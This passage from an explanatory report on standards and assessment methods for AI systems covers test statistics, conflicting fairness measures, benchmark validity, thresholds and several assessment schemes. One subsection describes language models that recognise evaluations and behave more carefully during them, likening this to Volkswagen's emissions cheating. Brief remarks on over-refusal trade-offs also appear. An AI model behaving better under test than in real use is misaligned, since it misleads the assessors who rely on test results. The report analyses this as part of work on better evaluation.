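The ISO/IEC 42119 series is closer to what a product assessor would need because it covers AI testing. Its overview, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, appeared in 2025 and explains how to apply an established family of software-testing standards to AI systems. Testers start from the system's risks and choose techniques that address them in the data, the model and the surrounding software. ISO and IEC planned further parts on subjects such as red-teaming and the quality of text-generating systems. The overview is a *technical specification*, which standards bodies use when a subject is still developing or they have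 not yet reached the agreement needed for a full standard. It can make different testers' work more consistent, but it does not specify which results are good enough.

In the United States, NIST's voluntary framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", NIST asks organisations to select suitable metrics, test systems before and after release, and involve people who did not build them. Its testing work has been more concrete. In 2024, NIST began a pilot programme, ARIA, that combined tests of the model, red-teaming, and trials in which ordinary people used the application. The draft method for designing evaluations, which ANSI described in 2026, continues that work.

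Singapore's AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022 and later released as open-source software, includes technical tests. A company answers questions about its procedures under 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight, then runs software that measures fairness, robustness and explainability on its own model and data. The toolkit then produces a report. The original tests suit models that classify cases or predict numbers, such as a credit-scoring model, and a separate tool called Moonshot tests large language models. The company still chooses which measure of fairness to apply, and AI Verify has no pass mark. One lender might report that it approves men and women at equal rates, while another reports that it rejects creditworthy men and women equally often. Both could be using the toolkit correctly, but a customer couldn't use their reports to compare them.

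The following table compares these schemes on the six matters that a standard procedure would have to settle.

| Element | AI Act with EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | NIST framework | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of assessment | Provider's management system, plus each high-risk system for its intended purpose | The organisation, within a scope it defines | Tester decides | Organisation decides | A model or application the company selects |
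| Tests | Provider must have test procedures, but chooses the tests | Organisation chooses | Describes techniques to choose from | Suggests what to measure | Supplies software for some properties |
| Thresholds | None | None | None | None | None |
| Assessor | Fixed by type of system | Independent body, if the organisation wants a certificate | Open | Open, with advice to involve independent people | Usually the company |
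| Report | Contents of the technical file and declaration fixed | Certificate and statement of applicability | Follows general software-testing practice | No fixed form | Standard report from the toolkit |
| New assessment | After a substantial modification | Yearly audits and renewal every three years | No fixed trigger | Regular review advised | No fixed trigger |

The last row doesn't show what is reassessed, which differs between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor re-examines the organisation on a schedule, and a product could change several times between visits. Under the AI Act, the assessor re-examines the product itself when it has been substantially modified.

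### Are process standards ahead of product tests?

The comparison suggests that standards for managing AI are further along than tests that hold AI products to fixed thresholds. The first harmonised standard under the Act concerns management. ISO and IEC published a certifiable management standard about two years before their overview of testing, which is not certifiable. None of the five schemes contains a general threshold.

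This lead may exist partly because standards bodies had decades of experience with management standards for quality and information security and could adapt their structure to AI. They had no comparable model for measuring robustness or bias. The European standard on accuracy and robustness could narrow the gap in 2027, but it would close the gap only if it contained pass marks. The JRC's doubts about prescribing accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system suggest that providers will still choose many of these thresholds themselves.

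The pattern also does not hold for some narrow tasks. For many years, NIST has tested face recognition software that developers submit. It runs every algorithm on the same images, which the developers have not seen, and publishes the error rates, so buyers can compare products directly. This fixes what is assessed, which tests are used, who runs them and how the results are reported. But NIST sets no pass mark, and it tests the algorithms without the cameras, lighting and staff of any particular airport.

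UN Regulation No 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars, also sets thresholds. It specifies test-track runs towards a stationary car and a crossing pedestrian dummy, with a maximum impact speed for each approach speed. An approved technical service conducts the tests, and the manufacturer must notify the approval authority of changes to the vehicle type. Many of these braking systems use learned image recognition, but the regulation applies to the whole car and has the same requirements for systems that don't. It comes close to settling all six matters, so machine learning does not in itself rule out a standard procedure. However, the regulation covers one function in a few staged situations, and a car that passes may still fail to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle at night.

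As of December 2026, no standard procedure exists for assessing AI systems in general, or for most of the uses that the AI Act classes as high-risk. A company can get a respected certificate for how it manages AI, but it can't yet get one showing that a hiring tool or a hospital alarm has passed an agreed test.

### Who writes the standards

If JTC 21 puts thresholds into its standards, its members will be deciding how many errors patients or job applicants should have to accept, so it is important to know who those members are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The group had already asked the Commission for the affiliations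 and for one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied that it had no record of the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission defended itself by saying that standard-setting is a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. It accepted a duty to monitor the process closely. It said that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, that CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on how they involved small companies and civil society, and that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, also worked on EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC.

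The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied. In an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards, but it had not decided whether the same holds for agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to find out whether the Commission could legally demand more openness from the standards bodies.

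In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account, reviews the substance of their work before approving it, and is trying to involve civil society more. But she stressed that standards play such a large role in applying EU law that the procedures for writing them should be transparent, and she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open. The Commission may decline these suggestions. Its published position is still the one from February, before the decision.

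The Commission's review only partly addresses the complaint. Officials can reject a standard that contradicts the Act, but they have much less basis for rejecting a pass mark that favours the companies whose employees proposed it, because the Act contains no figure to compare it with. Publishing the minutes would at least let outsiders see which alternatives the committee considered and who opposed them, though experts might speak less freely about their own products' failures if competitors could read the record.

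According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the Commission has proposed a law to replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation, which governs how CEN and CENELEC work with the EU. The Parliament and the Council could use the new law to require the openness that the Ombudsman can only recommend.

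## Why is a standard test procedure hard to write?

Even if CEN and CENELEC opened their committee to public view, its members would still have to decide what to test and which results are good enough. Some obstacles are technical, and engineers could reduce them with more data, better methods or more money. Others are choices that no experiment can settle, such as how many false alarms a hospital should accept to avoid missing one patient, and a standards body needs some authority to make them.

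### Random outputs and small samples

Chance affects a test score in two ways. Assessors test a system on a sample of cases, and a different sample would have given a different score. Many systems, including most chatbots, also select their outputs partly at random, so they may answer a question correctly today and get it wrong tomorrow.

A system that is accurate enough can still fail a test because of which cases happen to be sampled. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 92% across all the cases it could meet, and the procedure requires at least 90% on a test of 200 independent cases. The system passes with 180 or more correct answers and fails with 179 or fewer. On average it will get 200 × 0.92 = 184 right, with a standard deviation (how far results typically stray from the average) of √(200 × 0.92 × 0.08) ≈ 3.84. The boundary between failing and passing, 179.5, is therefore (184 −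 179.5) / 3.84 ≈ 1.17 standard deviations below the average. In a normal distribution, about 12% of results fall below that point, so the system would fail roughly one test in eight.

With 2,000 cases, the average is 1,840 correct answers and the standard deviation is about 12.1. The boundary is more than three standard deviations below the average, so the system fails less than once in a thousand tests. A longer test also makes it harder for a bad system to pass by luck. A system with a true accuracy of 88% would pass the 200-case test about 23% of the time and the 2,000-case test about 0.3%.

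If only 200 cases are available, the procedure could protect users by setting a higher passing score. It would have to require at least 188 correct answers to have less than a 5% chance of passing a system whose true accuracy is below 90%. But the system with 92% accuracy would then fail about four times in five. Statisticians can calculate both risks, but their calculations can't determine whether providers or users should bear more of the risk of an unlucky test.

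A test needs even more cases when the event it looks for is rare. On a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, 2,000 patient records include only about 100 who do. If the hospital alarm tool catches 80 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. Comparing men with women would leave about 50 deteriorating patients in each group, which would make the ranges even wider. The cases must also be independent, because ten readings from one patient provide much less information than one reading from each of ten patients.

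Random outputs also make tests hard to repeat. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that developers can make outputs repeatable by fixing the random seed (the number the software uses to generate its random choices) and controlling the hardware and software versions. But conditions in actual use often differ, because a provider may spread the work over many machines and update the model. An assessor can instead ask each question several times and report how much the answers vary. This measures the randomness but does not make up for having too few questions.

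Two laboratories may also get different results because they set up the same test differently. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared their rankings of AI models with those from HELM, an earlier large study. On ten tests the rankings mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. On four others, the average was only 0.25. In those four, models wrote their own answers and software checked whether these exactly matched the correct ones. HELM had given the models worked examples first and the new study had not, which probably changed the format of the answers. The comparison covered only three models, so the correlations are rough, but it suggests that a procedure must specify details as small as the wording of the instructions.

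Statisticians have long known how to handle most of these problems, but test designers often ignore their methods. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A standards body could remove this obstacle more easily than the others, by setting a minimum number of cases and requiring assessors to report a margin of error.

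### Fairness definitions that conflict

More data would not resolve a disagreement about what fairness means. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job. Half of group A is qualified, but only a fifth of group B is, perhaps because fewer of its members had access to the necessary training. A hiring tool selects 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

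| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 18 |
| Unqualified and selected | 5 | 8 |
| Total selected | 50 | 26 |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 90% | 69% |

The tool's error rates are the same for both groups. A qualified applicant has a 90% chance of selection in either group, which many people would call fair. But the tool selects 50% of group A and 26% of group B, a ratio of 0.52.

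In the United States, that ratio falls short of the *four-fifths rule*, part of the employee selection guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has applied since 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). However, they may excuse a gap larger than the rule allows if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or object to a smaller gap if it is significant both statistically and practically. An employer can also defend a tool that has an adverse impact by showing that it is a valid way to select people for the job. The employer in this example might well succeed, since the tool identifies qualified applicants accurately.

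The conflict follows from algebra. If a share *p* of a group's applicants is qualified, and the tool selects a share *t* of the qualified applicants and a share *f* of the unqualified ones, the group's selection rate is *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the selection rates can be equal only if *t* equals *f*. The tool would then be useless, because it would be as likely to select an unqualified applicant as a qualified one.

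The employer could meet the four-fifths rule by selecting more people from group B or fewer from group A, but either change would make the error rates unequal. If the employer selected 40 people from group B, which has only 20 qualified applicants, at least 20 of the 40 would be unqualified. The tool would then select at least 25% of the unqualified applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A. If the employer instead kept the 26 from group B and selected only 32 from group A, at most 64% of the qualified applicants in group A would be selected, compared with 90% in group B.

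Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of “fairness”*, proved a more general result about three ways of comparing groups:

- **Error rates:** how often the system predicts an event when it does occur and when it does not.
- **Reliability of predictions:** how often the event occurs when the system predicts it and when it does not.
- **Ratio of predictions to events:** in the hiring example, 50 selections for 50 qualified people in group A, and 26 for 20 in group B.

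If the event is more common in one group than in the other, the only systems that can score the same for both groups on all three measures are a perfect predictor and a trivial one that always gives the same answer. For any other system, making one measure equal will generally make the others unequal.

A perfect hiring tool would satisfy all three of Miconi's measures, but it would do even worse under the four-fifths rule. It would select the 50 qualified people in group A and the 20 in group B, so the ratio of selection rates would be 0.40. When the groups differ in this way, better technology therefore cannot make selection both accurate and equal in rate.

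The conflict matters less when the groups are similar. If 45 people in group B were qualified instead of 20, the same tool would select 46 of them, giving a ratio of 0.92, and 88% of those selected would be qualified, almost the same as in group A. The tool could then pass on every measure if the procedure allowed small gaps. But regulators usually worry most about fairness when groups differ a great deal, and in those cases a procedure has to specify which measure takes priority.

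That priority can change for legal and political reasons. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said that the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race and that the opinion would let businesses hire based on performance. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to take final action in November 2026 on withdrawing the relevant parts, effective January 2027, although other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. The government had changed its view of what an employer must do about unequal selection rates, although the method of calculating those rates had not changed since 1978.

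### Tests that measure something else

A large, repeatable test can still measure the wrong property, as Epic's own test of its first sepsis model partly did. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test's score is evidence of the property the test is meant to measure.

Bean and colleagues examined this problem in *benchmarks*, sets of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI models. They used keywords and an AI model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts then selected 445 of the rest. About 78% of these papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

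A test score can be misleading if the questions are unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues point out that a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on such an exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The questions may also have been in the model's training data. Models did markedly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, probably because some of the originals were in their training data.

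The review covered academic conferences, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies published elsewhere. One expert assessed most of the papers alone. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 53.4% figure counts papers that offered any evidence of validity, whether or not that evidence was good.

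Desai and colleagues tested validity more directly by comparing how 53 models ranked on 48 benchmarks, after excluding eight others that did not separate the models well or had formatting problems. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. But for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlations were often weak and sometimes negative. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

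BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, is an example. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that assumes men are stronger will choose John, but a model that reasons badly may choose him too. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model, so a company could improve its published bias score by making its model better at reasoning.

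The scoring method also had a large effect on rankings. Benchmarks that used another language model to grade written answers tended to produce similar rankings, even when they were meant to measure different things. In one analysis, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Weak correlations between bias benchmarks don't prove that the benchmarks are bad, because they may measure separate problems. A model could, for example, be biased against women in job advertisements but not against older people in medical advice. But if a standard merely required "a recognised bias benchmark", a provider could choose the one on which its model happened to do best. The standards body would first have to choose which kind of bias matters for the use in question. Checking whether a test detects that kind of bias is then a technical task, though an expensive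 one.

### Why one threshold cannot serve every use

Suppose a procedure required every AI system to be 95% accurate. A shop's chatbot that answers 94% of questions about returns correctly would fail, though most customers who got a wrong answer could phone the shop. A diagnostic tool might examine 10,000 scans, of which 50 show cancer. If it labelled every scan healthy, it would be right 9,950 times and pass with 99.5% accuracy, but it would miss all 50 cancers.

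Measuring missed cases and false alarms separately would show that the diagnostic tool is useless, but the procedure would still need a different threshold for each use. Let *M* be the harm from missing a serious case and *F* the harm from a false alarm. If a system estimates a probability *p* that a case is serious, raising an alarm is worthwhile when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently, when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

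A hospital might consider a missed tumour 99 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan. Its diagnostic tool should then flag any patient whose probability of cancer is above 1%, even though many of the alarms will be false. A shop might consider a missed complaint no worse than a few wasted minutes of an employee's time. Its chatbot should then pass a conversation to an employee only when the probability of a serious complaint is above 50%. A single threshold would not suit both, because at 1% the shop's employees would have to read many ordinary conversations, and at 50% the hospital would send home patients with a 40% chance of cancer.

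Engineers can measure how often each system is wrong, but *M* and *F* depend on who suffers from the error, whether anyone can correct it in time and what consequences an alarm has. Bisconti and Galisai make the same point about general standards for AI. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in a system that screens online posts would be unacceptable in one that supports diagnosis. Similarly, logs that are adequate for a retail chatbot would not be enough for a forensic investigation of a police system. Bisconti and Galisai would therefore leave the thresholds to standards for each sector.

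McCormack and Bendechache's *Ethical AI Governance* (2024), which drew on 34 papers about evaluating trustworthy AI, found that assessment criteria were inconsistent even among similar industries using similar methods. It also reports that lawyers and AI specialists disagree with lay people about what is fair. A hospital's doctors and patients could likewise disagree about how many false alarms are worth accepting, and a standards committee that set a limit would then be siding with one group.

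### Combining several properties into one verdict

A buyer usually wants one answer about a system, but assessors measure several properties. Suppose one hiring tool scores 95 out of 100 for accuracy and 70 for fairness, and a second scores 85 and 90. The second tool wins by 87.5 to 82.5 if both properties count equally, but the first wins by 88.75 to 86.25 if accuracy counts three times as much.

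More precise scores would not settle which tool is better, because the result depends on the weights. Even equal weights are not fully neutral. If an assessor graded fairness so leniently that both tools scored above 90, differences in accuracy would largely determine which tool had the higher total, even though the weights were still equal.

A procedure could avoid weights by setting a minimum for each property, in line with NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. But choosing the minimums requires similar judgements. If the procedure required 90 for accuracy and 80 for fairness, both tools would fail, and an employer might go back to a manual process that was worse than either. The second tool would pass if the accuracy minimum were lowered to 85, and the first would pass if the fairness minimum were lowered to 70 instead.

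The problem is particularly clear when improving one property tends to worsen another. Desai and colleagues found that models that did better on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of *over-refusal*, which check whether a model also refuses harmless ones. A provider could make its chatbot more cautious, which would raise the first score and lower the second but could leave their average unchanged. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child might prefer the cautious version, but it would be useless to a pharmacist asking about lethal doses.

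People can nevertheless agree on a combined score. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues observe that the parts of such a score need not correlate. The Apgar score is useful because doctors everywhere accept the same convention and know what to do when the total is low. A standards body could establish a similar convention for one kind of AI system, but no measurement could prove that people who disagreed with its weights were wrong.

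### Models that recognise a test

Some language models can detect when they are being tested. Signs of a test may include an unusually tidy scenario, an obviously fictional company, or a resemblance to published tests in the training data. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects these signs, its test results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

In 2015, American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during them. A language model can also behave differently when tested, even if nobody intended it to. Training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations may cause this without the developer noticing.

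Adding more test cases does not help if a model behaves better in tests than in real use. A longer test reduces random error, but the assessor only gets a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. The assessor needs cases that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence about its behaviour after release.

A standard procedure is meant to be public, but the more detail a standards body publishes about its test, the more easily a developer can train a model on it, and the more likely the model is to recognise it. A standards body can partly solve this by publishing the method and keeping the questions secret, as NIST does with the images in its face recognition tests. Bean and colleagues also recommend holding back some questions. Secret questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they may still look like test questions.

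The problem is much more serious for chatbots and for systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, where every file and message may provide a clue about whether the system is being tested. The hospital alarm tool receives only clinical measurements, which can look the same whether they come from stored records or live patients.

### What stable measurements would solve

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a standard test is possible even though AI systems will not always give identical outputs. They propose redefining reproducibility to mean that measured properties stay stable under controlled variation. Two laboratories could then get different answers to some questions, as long as their measurements of accuracy, for example, agreed within stated limits.

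Under one proposal, a laboratory first runs the test with fixed seeds and software versions to obtain a baseline. It then alters the conditions to resemble actual use, for instance by rewording questions or adding noise to the data, and measures how much the results change. It reports confidence intervals and the variation between runs and between types of hardware. The provider declares which parts of the system behave randomly and supplies a software environment in which outsiders can repeat the test.

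The same arithmetic can set the limits. If two laboratories each test the 92%-accurate system on their own 2,000 independent cases, their results will differ by less than about 1.7 percentage points in 95% of comparisons. With 200 cases each, the figure is about 5.3 points. A procedure could therefore require 2,000 cases and treat a difference of more than two points as a reason to investigate. This would largely solve the problem of random outputs and small samples, at least where enough cases exist and someone will pay for the testing.

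The proposal would help less with models that detect tests. Changing the wording or setting may reveal that a model behaves differently when a scenario looks artificial, but only if the laboratory happens to change the clues the model uses. A model that detects every version of the test could produce stable results and still behave differently with customers.

A stable test result is not necessarily valid. Every laboratory might obtain the same BBQ score for a model, and the score could still reflect the model's reasoning more than its bias. A procedure with stable results also needs thresholds, weights and a definition of fairness. Two laboratories could both find that the hiring tool has equal error rates and a selection ratio of 0.52, yet one could pass it and the other fail it unless the procedure stated which result determines whether a tool passes.

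## How are assessments carried out today, and are the results comparable?

If an employer wants a hiring tool assessed this year, someone has to choose a definition of fairness and a pass mark for that tool without waiting for a standards body. Current methods differ in who makes these choices. Under a German catalogue, the developer and the assessor make them and give written reasons. The Z-Inspection process relies on a panel of experts. New York City law specifies one calculation and leaves most other choices to employers and their auditors.

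### The Fraunhofer catalogue, step by step

In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) set out one of the more detailed public methods for assessing a single AI product. They work at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German applied research institute, and first published the guideline in German in 2021. A developer can use it to write documentation, which an expert then checks for plausibility, completeness and appropriateness. The verdict carries more weight if the expert also runs new tests instead of relying on the developer's results.

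The catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each step of an assessment requires someone to make a choice.

| Step | What the catalogue requires | What the developer or assessor must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | A description of the task, inputs, outputs, components, setting and unsuitable uses | Where the AI application ends and the surrounding system begins |
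| Protection needs | A rating of low, medium or high for each dimension, based on the damage a failure could do | The rating, and therefore which dimensions to leave out |
| Risk analysis | A list of relevant risks, and objectives that define an acceptable remaining risk | Which risks are relevant and how much risk may remain |
| Criteria | Metrics with target ranges, or qualitative criteria where numbers do not fit | The metrics and the targets |
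| Measures | Documents, test reports and planned processes for the data, the model, the surrounding software and later operation | Which measures to take, and whether together they are enough |
| Argument from evidence | An explanation of how far the measures meet the criteria, with a record of any shortfall | How serious each shortfall is |
| Remaining risk | A judgement on each dimension, then on the whole application | Which gaps to tolerate, and which dimension takes priority in a conflict |

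The ratings in the second step determine how much work follows, because a low rating ends the examination of that dimension. Reliability cannot receive a low rating, since an application whose errors did not matter could be replaced by one that gave random answers. For fairness, the catalogue's examples are a high rating for software that decides on visas, loans or medical treatment, a medium rating for speech recognition, and a low rating for software that predicts machine failures.

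The hypothetical hospital alarm tool would probably rate high for fairness, because it influences how soon a nurse reaches a patient. But an assessor could argue that it only makes a suggestion, and rate it medium. Both ratings lead to a full analysis, but the verdicts could differ because the assessor later weighs the remaining risk against the rating.

Poretschkin and colleagues set no thresholds because the right minimum depends on the use. Their example is the BLEU score, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one. A German standardisation roadmap recommended a score of at least 35 for social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. Where no such recommendation exists, the developer must propose a target and show that it suits the application. For the hospital tool, an assessor could reasonably accept a detection rate of 80% from a developer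 who cites the danger of missing a patient, and 70% from another who cites the shortage of nurses.

Missing a target does not always mean failure either. Suppose the hospital tool caught 76% of deteriorating patients instead of the promised 80%, because the developer had adjusted it to work equally well for men and women. The assessor would record the shortfall, but could accept it if it was small and the developer showed that the conflict between fairness and reliability made it unavoidable. The assessor can also approve a tool before anyone uses it. At that stage, the assessor judges whether the planned monitoring process would be good enough, since nobody can yet check whether staff follow it.

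A longer list of requirements does not necessarily remove this discretion. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a Swiss scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the certification company CertX from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 ways of meeting them. Under one objective, the applicant defines the performance metrics, states the expected performance and justifies the selection. The applicant also makes the first risk assessment, which the certifier then checks. There are 62 objectives for human oversight but only two for safety, and the published version leaves fairness for a later stage.

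### A trial on an art installation

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to the emotion-recognition software in RIOT, an art installation. A webcam films the viewer's face, and the story of a film changes with the viewer's expression. In an earlier assessment, the team had found faults in the software that they could not correct because nobody maintained it any longer, so they rebuilt the model from published descriptions. They assessed the copy, improved it and assessed it again. They were assessing their own work, and the copy may not behave exactly like the original.

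The study covers only part of a full assessment. Autischer and colleagues rated reliability, fairness and other dimensions as medium. The catalogue calls for a closer examination of dimensions with that rating, but they left out the other dimensions for lack of time.

The rebuilt model sorted faces into four emotions (anger, fear, calm and surprise) and was right about 54% of the time. Its training images came with no information on age, gender or race, so nobody could check whether it worked equally well for different groups. The researchers used another program to estimate these attributes and found that white and middle-aged faces dominated the images.

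Testing also exposed a fault that the existing documents had not revealed. They reported the model's accuracy and which emotions it confused, but not its confidence in its answers. In the new tests, its confidence was only about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it gave all four emotions equal probability. The researchers also measured *entropy*, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the options. The model's entropy was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options, so its probabilities were nearly equal even when it chose the right emotion.

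The researchers replaced the network, which had about 1,700 adjustable values, with one that had more than 300,000, and changed the training method. They added a third collection of photographs, halved the number of "calm" images, and made copies altered to imitate poor lighting, blur and head coverings. They also labelled the images by gender, race and age.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
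|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.8% and 66.2% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and African-American faces | Not measured | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 45.6% |

The improvement in accuracy is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The first figure comes from validation images in two collections, and the second from a separate test set that also included images from the new collection. These images may have been easier or harder to classify.

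The confidence figures are harder to interpret. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Autischer and colleagues treated higher confidence as a gain in reliability but reported no measure of calibration. If the 78.7% is an average over all the test images, the improved model was overconfident by about ten percentage points. The old model was underconfident, since it was right twice as often as its confidence suggested. This may partly reflect its training method, which did not reward realistic probabilities. The catalogue lists unrealistic estimates of uncertainty among the risks to reliability, so another assessor might have recorded a shortfall.

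Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. Its accuracy exceeded their 60% minimum, though the paper does not explain why 60% is enough. For people aged 70 or over, accuracy was well below that minimum and more than 22 points lower than for the other age groups. The researchers accepted this because they could not find more photographs of older people, who are not the installation's main audience, but said that in other settings the gap would have to be closed before certification. A stricter assessor using the same catalogue and figures could have failed the model on fairness.

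The trial supports using the catalogue to guide developers more than using it to reach a verdict. Because they had to examine fairness, the researchers obtained data they had lacked, and the tests led them to correct a fault they couldn't see by measuring accuracy alone. But one team's assessment of its own system can't show whether another team would have passed it.

### Expert panels and graded interviews

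Z-Inspection relies more on its assessors' expertise than on a fixed list of questions. It began as a university project in which computer scientists tried to apply the European Commission's ethics guidelines to a real system. They could judge the technology but not its medical or ethical consequences, so they recruited doctors, lawyers, ethicists and other specialists. Its developers now recommend teams of 10 to 20 experts, who volunteer their time.

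The team first checks for conflicts of interest and agrees on what it will examine. It then writes *socio-technical scenarios*, which describe how particular people would use the system and how it would affect them. For the hospital tool, one scenario might follow a night nurse who receives three alarms at once. The system's owners must support their claims with evidence, and groups of specialists independently list the problems they see. The team matches these problems to the seven European requirements, merges the lists by consensus and recommends changes. It does not pass or fail the system, and the owners may ignore its advice.

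The developers of Z-Inspection tried it on four medical systems and one environmental system before publishing their reflections on it, including one that recognised cardiac arrest in emergency calls and one that monitored heathland from satellite images. When doctors and other experts disagreed about a tool for detecting skin cancer, the discussion helped its owners reconsider its main purpose, which a numerical score would probably not have done.

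The trials also showed how much the results depend on who takes part. More than 40 experts assessed software that helps radiologists examine the lungs of Covid-19 patients, and they listed over 50 problems. Different groups assigned similar problems to very different requirements, so the team used language software to find the overlaps. A count of the problems under "transparency" would therefore have reflected the group that sorted them as well as the software. The volunteers also lacked the time or expertise for code reviews, security reviews and red-teaming.

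*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more structured procedure for outside assessors. It calls the procedure *assurance*, an accounting term for an examination of both an organisation's results and how it produces them. The assessor interviews the system's leaders, designers, developers, deployers and users, and the people it affects. The questions cover every stage from the decision to use AI to monitoring after release. The assessor also collects data, code and documents.

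The assessor then fills in a *maturity matrix*, a table that describes four levels of practice from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The assessor grades the process and the outcome separately for each topic, and rules convert these grades into one of four overall ratings. One rating means the assessor had too little access to reach a judgement, so a company cannot earn a good rating by withholding its files.

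The matrix gives assessors a common language, but some of its levels are hard to tell apart. For example, one topic is whether the developers understand how the AI system will fit into existing work. The description of the second level uses the phrase "room for improvement", and that of the third uses "some room for improvement". The surrounding text gives more guidance, but two careful assessors could still choose different levels.

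Two members of the research team tried the procedure on real systems. They interviewed four people about a tool that tagged business documents at a large company, and seven about a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. At the company, they learned that managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the business was doing something with AI, and that its intended users had hardly been consulted. This finding came too late to help because the company had already retired the tool. At the agency, a user wanted to know how the housing tool affected people but had no way to find out.

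These trials tested only part of the method. Kim and colleagues revised it after working on the first system, and they did not collect training data, performance results or documents for either system. The trials therefore showed that the interviews can uncover problems, but not that the matrix grades outcomes reliably. Six outside experts generally found the method comprehensive. Some warned that assessors might judge inconsistently, and one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to it. PwC, an accounting firm that might benefit from a market in AI assurance, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research.

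### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require outside audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that the tool is in use.

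The auditor calculates the share of candidates that the tool selects in each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share to get its *impact ratio*, which the four-fifths rule compares with 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating it.

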